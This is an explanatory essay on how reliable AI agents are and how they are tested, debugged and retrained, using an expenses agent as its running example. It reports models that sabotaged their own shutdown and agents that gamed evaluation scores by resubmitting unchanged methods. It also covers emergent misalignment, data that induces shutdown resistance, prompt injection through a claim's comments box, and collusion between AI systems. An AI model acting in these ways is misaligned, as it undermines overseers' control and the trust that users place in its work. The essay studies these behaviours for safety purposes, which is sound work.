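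*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) confirmed this weakness. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected for these zeros using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu instead split the rare event into a series of more likely steps inside the model, much as a one-in-a-billion event can consist of nine successive events that each have a one-in-ten chance. Their method beat the best earlier one on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted as much worse, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A company deciding whether to trust an agent is usually safer overestimating the chance of failure than underestimating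 it.

This work shows that developers can sometimes estimate failure probabilities far lower than the same number of random tests could detect. But the models in both studies had at most four layers, the failure was a single fragment of text, and the researchers had defined the range of inputs exactly. These conditions are far simpler than those of an agent that reads documents, uses tools and acts over many steps.

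### A million trials at once

Software has an advantage over a human candidate for a position of authority, because testers can copy it and run the copies in parallel. If the expenses agent takes a second to make a decision, 1,000 copies can make 300,000 decisions in five minutes. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can check the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 months. But they considered this irrelevant to flight control, where the software handles ten or more inputs a second. They also assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant computer.

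AI models are cheap to copy. A million copies, each driving or flying in a simulator at normal speed, would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. The main uncertainty would then be whether the simulator reproduces dangers so rare that its designers may never have seen them. If it simulates fog unrealistically, for example, running more copies in the same fog doesn't help. The trials also have to differ from one another.

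Judging the answers is another bottleneck, which Butler and Finelli noted can take much longer than running the program. The company could use old claims whose correct outcomes it has on record, but those records would have to contain far fewer than one mistake in 100,000. Parallel testing is therefore most useful where a computer can check the result quickly and with certainty, such as whether an agent has made two sets of accounts balance.

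People get authority on much less evidence. A driving test usually lasts less than an hour. Researchers who observed American pharmacies found a clinically important error in about one prescription in 900. Showing that a new pharmacist was no worse would take about 2,700 prescriptions without such an error, and no employer asks for this. It seems unfair to demand 300,000 decisions without a serious failure from an agent when a clerk can start work after an interview.

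Employers can rely on an interview because they already have strong, well-founded beliefs about people, or priors in Bayesian terms. Long experience shows how people who pass a test tend to behave afterwards, and a clerk who handles ordinary claims sensibly is unlikely to pay a stranger a fortune the next day. Nobody has comparable experience with a new AI model, and its success on one kind of task is a less dependable guide to its performance on another than a person's would be. More testing can make up for much of this in a job like approving expenses, where the company knows what its claims look like.

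## Do more capable general systems fail less predictably?

The engineer who answered Shapira said that surplus computing power and continued thinking make an AI erratic. Researchers can test this by giving an AI the same task many times and separating the errors that repeat from those that vary between runs. If the engineer is right, the errors that vary should increase as models get larger or think for longer.

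### Bias and variance

If an agent reads the same 100-euro receipt many times, its bias is the gap between its average reading and the true amount. Its variance is the average squared distance of the readings from their average. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. In this table, each agent gives its two readings equally often.

| Agent | Readings (euros) | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Random share |
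|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 98 and 114 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 64% |

All three have the same total error. The company could correct agent A by subtracting 10 euros from every reading, but no fixed correction would help with agent B.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied this split to language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They call the random share of a model's error its error-incoherence, which is 0 if every error repeats and 1 if every error is random. Because it is a share, a model that makes fewer errors than another can still have higher error-incoherence.

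The researchers ran each model at least 30 times on each task. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs that automatic tests could check, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Multiple-choice answers can't be averaged like amounts in euros, so for those questions they used an equivalent formula based on the probability of each answer. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The research was done in summer 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of these.

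### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues report, as their most robust finding, that the random share of a model's error rose with the length of its reasoning or the number of actions it took, in every kind of task. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty alone might have produced this pattern. To check, they compared the longer half of repeated runs of the same question with the shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the random share of error was much higher in the longer one.

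*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that this may reflect the questions rather than the models. A short argument may lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could lead to more. Long reasoning could also be a symptom of confusion. A clerk who can't read a receipt will look at it for longer and is also more likely to guess.

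Another of the study's experiments comes closer to testing the engineer's view, because the researchers controlled how much the models thought instead of only observing it. When they raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, accuracy on GPQA improved, and the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If extra thinking made models erratic, the random share should have risen. The companies don't publish how these budgets work, so the result is hard to interpret in detail, but it counts against the engineer's view. An unusually long run is still a useful warning, so a company could send a claim to a clerk whenever the agent spends far longer on it than on similar claims.

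### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of question difficulty. On easy MMLU questions, the random share of their errors fell with size. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their systematic error (bias) much faster than their random error (variance), which suggests that they learned what to aim for before they learned to reach it consistently. These networks had at most 5 million parameters (the numbers set in training), so they are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

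The study also cites a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, so it adds little to the experiments.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by LessWrong user RobertM, argues that in most of the experiments the random share of errors fell or stayed level as models grew. It also objects to the word "incoherence", because the measure would rate a model that almost never fails as highly incoherent if its few failures were random, and a broken model that gave the same answer to everything as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post announcing the study and revised the post to make clear that the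 measure concerns only the make-up of errors. He still considered the finding about task length "extremely robust", but called the relationship between incoherence and intelligence complex.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more serious problem in how the score is calculated. For multiple-choice questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. If the most common answer is right, every wrong answer differs from it and so counts as random, however rare wrong answers are. Graham and colleagues used the original study's code to score invented results. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125.

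Scoring models by the share of their wrong answers that are random can make a more consistent model look more erratic. Suppose a small model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right six times and always gives the same wrong answer to the second. Four of its 14 wrong answers are random, so it scores about 0.29. A larger model gets the first question right eight times and the second every time. It gives only two wrong answers, but both are random, so it scores 1.

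Graham and colleagues then compared the smallest and largest models in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on four other measures, including how often two runs disagreed and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. All four were lower for the largest model in every family, both on the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA. The larger models therefore gave fewer erratic answers, even where such answers made up a larger share of their remaining errors. The number of erratic answers is the better test of the engineer's claim, because the risk from them depends on how often they occur, not on their share of all errors.

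The flaw doesn't readily explain the finding about longer reasoning, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, and lower accuracy tends to reduce the score.

### Newer models, and narrow versions of them

A model can change its answer without making a mistake if its instruction has two reasonable readings or if it is choosing between equally good options. Graham and colleagues cite tests in which models sabotaged their own shutdown to finish a task. The resistance largely disappeared when other researchers stated in the instructions that shutdown took priority.

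To exclude such cases, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 clear questions with high stakes or plain answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question 20 times to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the answers into groups that contradicted one another. Depending on the model, all 20 answers agreed on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. This suggests that earlier studies exaggerated the problem by counting harmless variation, but it does not prove that these models are consistent in general, because the researchers designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions.

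The stronger model also did better when the instructions varied. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on instructions about how many words to write. GPT-5's score fell from 96 to 88 per cent when it had to succeed across several variants of an instruction, while Qwen3-32B's fell from 83 to 40 per cent.

The most erratic models in the tests by Graham and colleagues were general models that researchers had trained further on narrow material. One was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write code with hidden security flaws. When the researchers asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original took the same position every time. This version also scored 16 percentage points lower than the original on a test of school mathematics, and another narrowly trained version scored 20 points lower.

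These results are some evidence against the engineer's advice to cut a general model down to a narrow one, because narrow training can make a model more erratic outside its speciality. But they don't test that advice fairly, because much of the training material was deliberately bad, and the engineer would also restrict the inputs so that stray questions never reached the model. The erratic behaviour may also be avoidable. In a small trial with models trained on politically slanted economics, adding an equal number of ordinary examples restored their consistency.

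### Different errors need different remedies

If an agent's errors are random, a company can reduce them by running the agent several times and taking the majority decision. If each run independently has a one-in-ten chance of approving a certain bad claim, the majority of three runs will approve it 2.8 per cent of the time. Hägele and colleagues tested a similar method by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. If an agent always misreads a certain tax form, taking a majority won't help, because every run will make the same mistake. The company has to find the pattern, then correct the agent or send those forms to a clerk.

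The company also has to collect the votes before it acts. This is easy for an expense claim, because the company can run the agent three times before paying. Hägele and colleagues point out that it is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, which usually cannot undo a step and try again.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, divides the errors by cause. An agent might approve a forbidden purchase because it lost track of a rule it had read much earlier, because it never looked for the rule, or because it gave the rule too little weight. Repeating the rule just before the decision should fix the first problem. The second needs an agent that asks or investigates before acting, and the third may need better training. The post predicts that lost information causes most of the randomness in long tasks and proposes experiments to check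 this, but reports no results.

Errors that nobody can anticipate require more checking than their rate suggests, because people have to look for them everywhere. If an agent processes 1,000 claims and makes mistakes only on the 50 in foreign currencies, a clerk can check just those 50. If the mistakes could be anywhere, the clerk has to check all 1,000, which is 20 times the work and leaves little reason to use the agent.

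Bengio and colleagues describe AI performance as "jagged" because leading systems can answer expert-level questions but still struggle to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in a long task. Managers often save effort by checking only the hard cases, on the assumption that anyone who can do those can do the easy ones. A manager who checked an AI system this way would miss these failures.

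### What broad knowledge can prevent

Narrow systems can also fail in surprising ways. A simple expense program that reads 48,50 euros on a German receipt as 4,850 makes the same mistake every time. A language model will probably read the comma correctly without anyone at the company having to foresee the problem, because its training data included many German prices. It may also detect that 4,850 euros is an odd price for a lunch.

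This supports Shapira's expectation that general systems will match or surpass narrow ones. A narrow system can handle only the situations its makers thought of or collected examples of, whereas a general model may cope with one they missed. This advantage should be largest in jobs where new situations keep arising. The general model has a drawback if it occasionally misreads a plain British receipt that the simple program would always get right. The narrow design does better if it can recognise an unfamiliar receipt and pass it to a clerk, but the program accepted the German receipt because it looked valid.

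### Inputs designed to cause failure

In the thread under *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, the engineer also raised the threat of malware, meaning any information that makes an AI stop doing its job, and added that humans are extremely vulnerable to it too. For example, a caller can talk a clerk into paying a false invoice. An expenses agent faces the same danger from a claim written specifically to get its approval.

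An average failure rate is a poor measure of this danger, because it is based on the claims that people happen to submit, while an attacker chooses the claims most likely to fool the agent. The company needs the agent to resist every attempt, so the relevant measure of its reliability is pass^k. An attacker needs only one success, the chance of which is given by pass@k and rises quickly with repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of working, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 300.

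Making the agent more consistent doesn't stop attackers from exploiting it. When its decisions vary from run to run, an attacker can submit the same claim until the agent approves it. Removing that variation makes it useless to resubmit a rejected claim, but any wording that works once will then work every time, on every copy of the agent.

Ordinary pressure seems to have little effect on current models. Graham and colleagues asked models 20 factual questions, both neutrally and with irrelevant additions such as a threat or the offer of a tip. Every unmodified OpenAI and Anthropic model kept the same position on at least 17 of the 20. But the researchers fixed these additions in advance, whereas an attacker would keep changing the wording until something worked. A failure rate for hostile inputs is therefore informative only if it is reported with the attackers' skill, number of attempts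 and knowledge of the system. It also has to be updated regularly, because attackers learn from one another.

Narrow systems are also harder to manipulate, which is an advantage unrelated to randomness. A program that accepts only an amount, a date and a category gives an attacker few ways to influence it, though someone can still enter a false amount. A company could restrict a general agent in the same way by removing the comments box from its claim form. But it would lose the explanations that honest employees give for unusual claims, which a general agent can understand, unlike a simple program.

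## Can a general reasoning system be debugged after it fails?

Suppose a fraudster writes something in the comments box of a claim form that gets a company's expenses agent to pay out 50,000 euros. To debug the agent, the company's engineers have to reproduce the failure, find its cause, fix it, and show that the fix broke nothing else.

In an ordinary program these steps can be routine. If the expense program misreads the comma on a German receipt, a programmer can file the receipt again, trace the figure to the faulty line of code, fix that line and rerun the company's tests. The engineer who answered Shapira thought nobody could do the same for an AI that had spare computing power and kept thinking.

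### Making the failure happen again

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally draws one at random according to these probabilities. At a setting called temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output, but the output often varies.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces the variation to rounding. Computers store the model's numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the result. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the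 batch can change the order of the additions. One user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

A lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". If the rarer wording had been a wrong payment, an engineer would have needed about 125 reruns on average to reproduce it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can also change the answers. The problem is worst in models that reason at length,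 because an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed the model down. In a test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the original calculations, 55 seconds with the new ones, and 42 seconds after the lab improved one component. The lab attributed much of the delay to software that nobody had yet tuned for speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the method for SGLang, a program that many organisations use to run language models.

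The repeatable mode has to be on when the failure occurs. If the engineers turn it on afterwards, they will get the same answer every time, but it may be the correct answer instead of the original error. To reproduce the failure, they also need the same hardware and software, and a full record of what the agent received, including every document it opened and every result from its tools. If the agent ran above temperature zero, they also need the random numbers it used.

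With all this, a language model is easier to replay than the engineer expected. Its temporary state consists of the text it has written so far and internal numbers that it can recalculate from that text and its weights. The record may be long, but a company can store it. A company that rents its model over the internet depends on the provider to keep the record. An AI that kept changing its weights as it worked would be harder to replay.

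Repeatable behaviour can still be unpredictable. The agent may make the same decision on the same claim every time, yet engineers would have to run it to find out what it would do if one word of the claim changed. They can replay the 50,000-euro payment to study that failure, but the replay doesn't show how many similar failures they have yet to see.

### Two investigations

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that answers were getting worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains what the company's engineers eventually found.

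The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. From 5 August it affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work between servers made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests. The second bug, a wrong setting, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word.

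The third bug affected the step that picks out the most probable tokens. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method for this, and a fault in the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chips) sometimes made the method return completely wrong results. In December 2024 the engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid this bug. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the bug.

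All three faults were in the ordinary software that runs the models, not in the models' weights, but they were still hard to find. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. They did not deploy a fix for the first bug until 4 September.

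The models did make the search harder. People's opinions of Claude's answers always vary, so the first complaints looked normal. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

OpenAI investigated a fault in its models after ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. On those figures, Nerdy responses averaged nearly 80 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. OpenAI found that one of the signals used to score answers in training had favoured those that mentioned such creatures. The habit then spread to the other personalities. Gizmodo's *The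 goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit, especially if developers reuse the model's answers as training examples.

Finding the faulty reward gave OpenAI enough information to act on the goblins without explaining them in terms of individual weights. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered the training data. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says that the next model, GPT-5.5, had the habit too because its training had started before the company found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

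The word "goblin" is easy to notice and count. If a reward had instead made the expenses agent slightly too willing to approve claims, no odd word would have revealed the problem, and the company might have needed months of audits to detect the pattern.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can reveal things the result does not. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods, and used another copy of the model to look for cheating in their transcripts. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which revealed a motive that the scores alone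 would not have shown.

Anthropic's study summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal its misbehavior. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that the same may not be true of future models. The 39 cases include only those that left some trace in a transcript.

The reason a model writes down for a decision may not be the real cause, but engineers can test it. If the expenses agent wrote that it approved a payment because of a manager's note, they can delete the note and run the claim again. If the agent still approves the payment, the note was not needed for the decision.

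### Looking inside the model

Researchers use interpretability tools to look for the causes of a model's behavior in the numbers inside it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, after training on computer code with deliberate security flaws, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Later that year, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used one of these tools to investigate why (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

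Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features that people can often interpret. They compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training and shortlisted the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most. Then they strengthened or weakened these features to see how the model's behaviour changed. The one they called the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained versions. Its activity also sometimes indicated a problem before the researchers' ordinary tests detected one.

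In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of experiment on four open models. By strengthening single features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They could also return misbehaving models almost to normal. They then looked for text related to these features in a million web documents of the kind used in training, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

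This is good evidence of a cause, because the researchers changed one thing inside the model and its behaviour changed as predicted. But they were explaining a broad shift in character that they had deliberately produced, and they had the earlier version for comparison. Neither study explains an individual wrong decision, such as a bad payment or a crash. A company that rents its model usually can't look inside it.

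### Sending the AI to driving school

The engineer predicted that after a crash nobody could explain, people could only give the AI lots of practice on the situation in which it had crashed. This training might not carry over to slightly different situations, or it might change behaviour unrelated to driving.

Wang and colleagues found side effects well beyond code. They trained versions of GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and all became broadly misaligned. When a user asked the version trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on good advice in the same subjects didn't cause this, and a company repairing its agent would train it on correct decisions. The damage was also easy to undo, since training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed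 the misbehaviour in the model that had learned to write insecure code.

Harmless-looking data can have side effects too. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of business-skills examples that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After release, the company found that the examples had made the model less honest. Ye and colleagues automated the search for such data and found 6,575 sets that read like normal training material but produce one of eight unwanted behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. In tests on 64 sets, machine-learning researchers predicted the behaviour 63 per cent of the time and a leading AI model 86 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

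Ye and colleagues searched specifically for surprising data, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often normal training goes wrong. It does show that a developer can't rely on people to spot the problem by reading the data, though AI models might catch many cases.

Anthropic's fix for dishonesty in Opus 4.7 may have made the next model more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, Anthropic left the business-skills component out of Opus 4.8's training. That component had also taught the model to withstand hostile agents. Opus 4.8 was more honest, but the blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it was somewhat worse at resisting prompt injection, and thinks the missing training was probably the reason.

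The best evidence that retraining can work comes from Chen and colleagues. They set teams of five Opus 4.8 agents to repair ten kinds of failure, including deception and falling for prompt injection, in small open models. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores on three to five benchmarks, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had earlier reported similar success with a repair agent on a few failures, including political bias.

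Larger models seem repairable as well. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8 to repair. They had it work on all ten failures together, because fixing one can worsen another, and rejected any method that made one significantly worse. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after full training.

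These results are evidence that retraining can at least partly repair a general model. But closing 26 per cent of the gap leaves most of the failure in place, and closing even 96 per cent may not be enough for a dangerous job. The researchers also did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training.

The study suggests that practising only the situation that caused the crash may not be enough, because the agents' improvements did not generalise when they worked with only one benchmark. Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Researchers already had several tests for each of these failures. A company that has just discovered a new kind of fraud has only one example, and would have to collect or invent many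 varied ones before it could train against the fraud or measure the improvement.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents overlook, leaving developers falsely confident. This is mainly a concern where success is hard to judge, so it applies more to checking whether an agent has aims of its own than to checking whether it still approves a forged receipt.

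### Showing that nothing else broke

After changing an ordinary program, programmers can usually focus their tests on the parts that use the changed code. Retraining a model can affect unrelated tasks, so its developers can't tell which tests are safe to skip. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training on documents can link two behaviours in a model, so that later training on one brings out the other. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that developers can observe such side effects only by testing the finished model.

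The developer of a general model has no complete list of what to test. Chen and colleagues checked that their repairs had not damaged performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but acknowledge that other abilities may have suffered.

Even a partial list of requirements takes a lot of testing. Suppose a developer lists 1,000 things a model must do correctly, and wants 95 per cent confidence that it fails at each less than once in 1,000 attempts. By the rule of three, the model must complete about 3,000 attempts at each without a failure, or three million in total, and the developer must repeat the tests after every update. Some failures may also occur only when two conditions combine, such as a foreign receipt and a long comment, and 1,000 conditions make almost 500,000 pairs.

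The developer could look only for a decline since the last version, which takes fewer attempts. But if each of the 1,000 comparisons has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless update will set off about 50 that someone has to investigate. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real declines.

Developers therefore also rely on monitoring and user reports after release. After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems and asked users to keep reporting odd behaviour. This is reasonable for a chatbot, because the company can restore an earlier version after a few bad answers, but it comes too late if an agent's first bad decision is to make a large payment.

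A developer can avoid much of the retesting by adding an instruction instead of changing the weights, as OpenAI did with its instruction about goblins. An instruction is quick to add and easy to remove, but it leaves the cause of the failure in place, and the model may not always follow it.

### Compared with a clerk or an ordinary program

A human official's reasoning is opaque too. If a clerk approves a fraudulent claim, the manager can ask why, but the clerk may have forgotten, be mistaken about the reason, or lie. The manager also can't rerun the decision, because the clerk can't see the claim for the first time again.

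The company can do this with the agent as often as it likes, changing one detail each time, such as removing the comment, replacing the employee's name or halving the amount. If deleting one sentence always turns an approval into a rejection, the company has found what triggered the payment, even if it can't explain how the weights produced the approval. A similar finding about a bus crash would be less than the full explanation the engineer wanted, but more informative than the crash rate Shapira thought sufficient.

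Clerks are often easier to correct than models. A manager who explains a fraud to a clerk can expect the clerk to recognise similar ones, and has no reason to fear that the lesson will make the clerk dishonest about something else. The experience with Opus 4.7 shows that developers can't assume this about a model. But a successful repair reaches every copy of the agent at once, as does a bad one, whereas a company has to teach its clerks individually.

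When a job is simple enough for an ordinary program, the program is the easiest of the three to repair. Programmers can trace a wrong figure to a line of code, and they can often limit what a change affects. This supports the engineer's preference for simple parts, but nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that judges the explanations in a comments box. For that job, the practical alternatives to a general model are a person and a narrower trained model.

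How well a company can debug a general agent also depends on how often the agent fails. An agent that processes expenses makes enough small mistakes for the company to collect a varied set of examples, retrain the agent on some of them and test it on the rest. If an agent driving a bus has a rare crash, engineers have only one example, so they would have to simulate many variations of it before they could tell whether retraining had worked.

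## Are systems built from narrow parts more reliable?

Simple parts make an ordinary program easier to debug. The engineer who answered Shapira wanted AI products to keep this advantage, and gave a common design for self-driving cars as an example.

### Judging one moment at a time

A frame-by-frame system processes one frame at a time and keeps only a small, structured record of the previous one. For example, a car's camera might take ten pictures a second. One part of the software finds the objects in each picture, and another matches them with the objects in the previous record. If a pedestrian was 20 metres away in the last picture and is 19.8 metres away in this one, the gap is closing at 2 metres per second. The software predicts where each object will move, chooses how to steer and brake, and writes a new record of each object's type, position and speed. It then discards the picture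 and processes the next one.

Each decision depends only on the current picture and the record, so testers can make up any combination of the two and see what the car would do, without first driving for hours to reach that state. They can test the part that finds pedestrians separately from the part that brakes. After a crash, they can rerun the decision from the saved picture and record if the computer repeats its calculations exactly. The record also has no space for general thoughts, as the engineer pointed out, so the software can't write down a plan to pursue later.

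The design works only if the record holds everything about the past that matters. If a child runs behind a parked van and the record lists only visible objects, a tenth of a second later the car will treat the street as empty. Designers can add hidden objects to the record, but every addition gives testers more combinations to cover. Even with a tiny record, nobody can test every possible picture of a street. Each new picture does, however, give the car another chance to detect a pedestrian it missed.

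An expenses agent could work similarly. The company would start a new session for every claim and give the agent a short record, such as the employee's remaining budget. A persuasive comment on one claim could then not influence the next.

### Turning a general model into a narrow one

The engineer's working rule was to use the simplest part that does the job. For jobs that need abilities only a general model has, the engineer proposed distilling the model, restricting its inputs and freezing its weights.

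The company could distil a large model for expenses by having it decide 100,000 old claims, then training a much smaller model to give the same answers. The small model would be cheaper and have less computing power to spare. It would also copy any mistake the large model makes consistently, and might lack the broad knowledge that lets the large one read a German price correctly.

The company could restrict the inputs to an amount, a date and a category. Freezing the weights ensures that the version it tested makes the decisions. Language models normally run with frozen weights, but an agent built on a language model can still carry information from one claim to the next in the text it writes to itself, so the company would also have to clear that text between claims.

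The company could take only some of these steps, restricting the inputs and clearing the text but keeping the large model. That would preserve the model's knowledge, but also the surplus computing power that worried the engineer. In tests by Graham and colleagues, narrow training made some general models more erratic, although much of the training material was deliberately bad. That is a reason to try limiting the job before shrinking the model.

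### What SpaceX flies

The engineer cited SpaceX's flight electronics as the gold standard of deterministic design, with steps that people can see. Public accounts partly support this. *ELC* (Edge, 2013), a report from the Embedded Linux Conference, describes a talk by Robert Rose, who led SpaceX's flight software team. Rose said that the software records measurements of everything it does, and that SpaceX stores them with the version of all the code that was running, so that engineers can reproduce what happened. SpaceX uses the same programs to search for problems in data from developers' tests and from real missions. After choosing a version of the operating system's core, the team tries not to change it.

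The computers are less simple than the engineer's rule suggests. SpaceX's rockets and its Dragon spacecraft run Linux, the general-purpose operating system that the engineer avoided by choosing microcontrollers over the Raspberry Pi. According to Hackaday's *The Usage Of Embedded Linux In Spacecraft* (2024), the main flight computers use fairly ordinary processors, and three of them run the same calculations so that the system can drop a result that doesn't match the others. Rose said his team had no hard real-time requirements, meaning it didn't need a guarantee that every calculation would finish by a fixed deadline. Such guarantees are one of the main reasons for choosing a microcontroller.

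Slashdot's *How SpaceX Uses Linux, Chromium, C++ and Open Source Libraries* quotes the company's software team as saying that every on-board computer either runs Linux or is a microcontroller with no operating system. The system that destroys a rocket if it goes dangerously off course uses microcontrollers. SpaceX seems to reserve the simplest parts for jobs that are both simple and critical, and to make general computers dependable through testing, records and duplication. That gives Shapira's side some support, because general computers fly the rocket. But people wrote the flight software for a known job, so the example provides little evidence about an AI that works out for itself what to do.

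### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case for building advanced AI from many limited systems, which Drexler calls services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A general agent, by contrast, would pursue open-ended goals for as long as it ran.

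Drexler still expects the collection of services to become general as a whole, because some of them will develop new ones. If a company needed to automate a task that no existing service could do, it would ask a development service for a new product instead of handing the task to an all-purpose agent. Some of the products might be agents, but progress would not depend on them.

Much of Drexler's case concerns how developers can control AI services. They can limit what a service does by restricting the information and resources it receives, even if they can't interpret the network inside it. Services can also compete and check one another's work. Drexler argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, which would help the engineer's plan to design around a treacherous AI.

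Drexler's services can be large and know a great deal. His example is translation, which improves with extensive knowledge of the world, although the system still only translates. So Drexler would narrow the task and keep the knowledge broad, whereas the engineer's distilled model would probably handle fewer tasks and know less.

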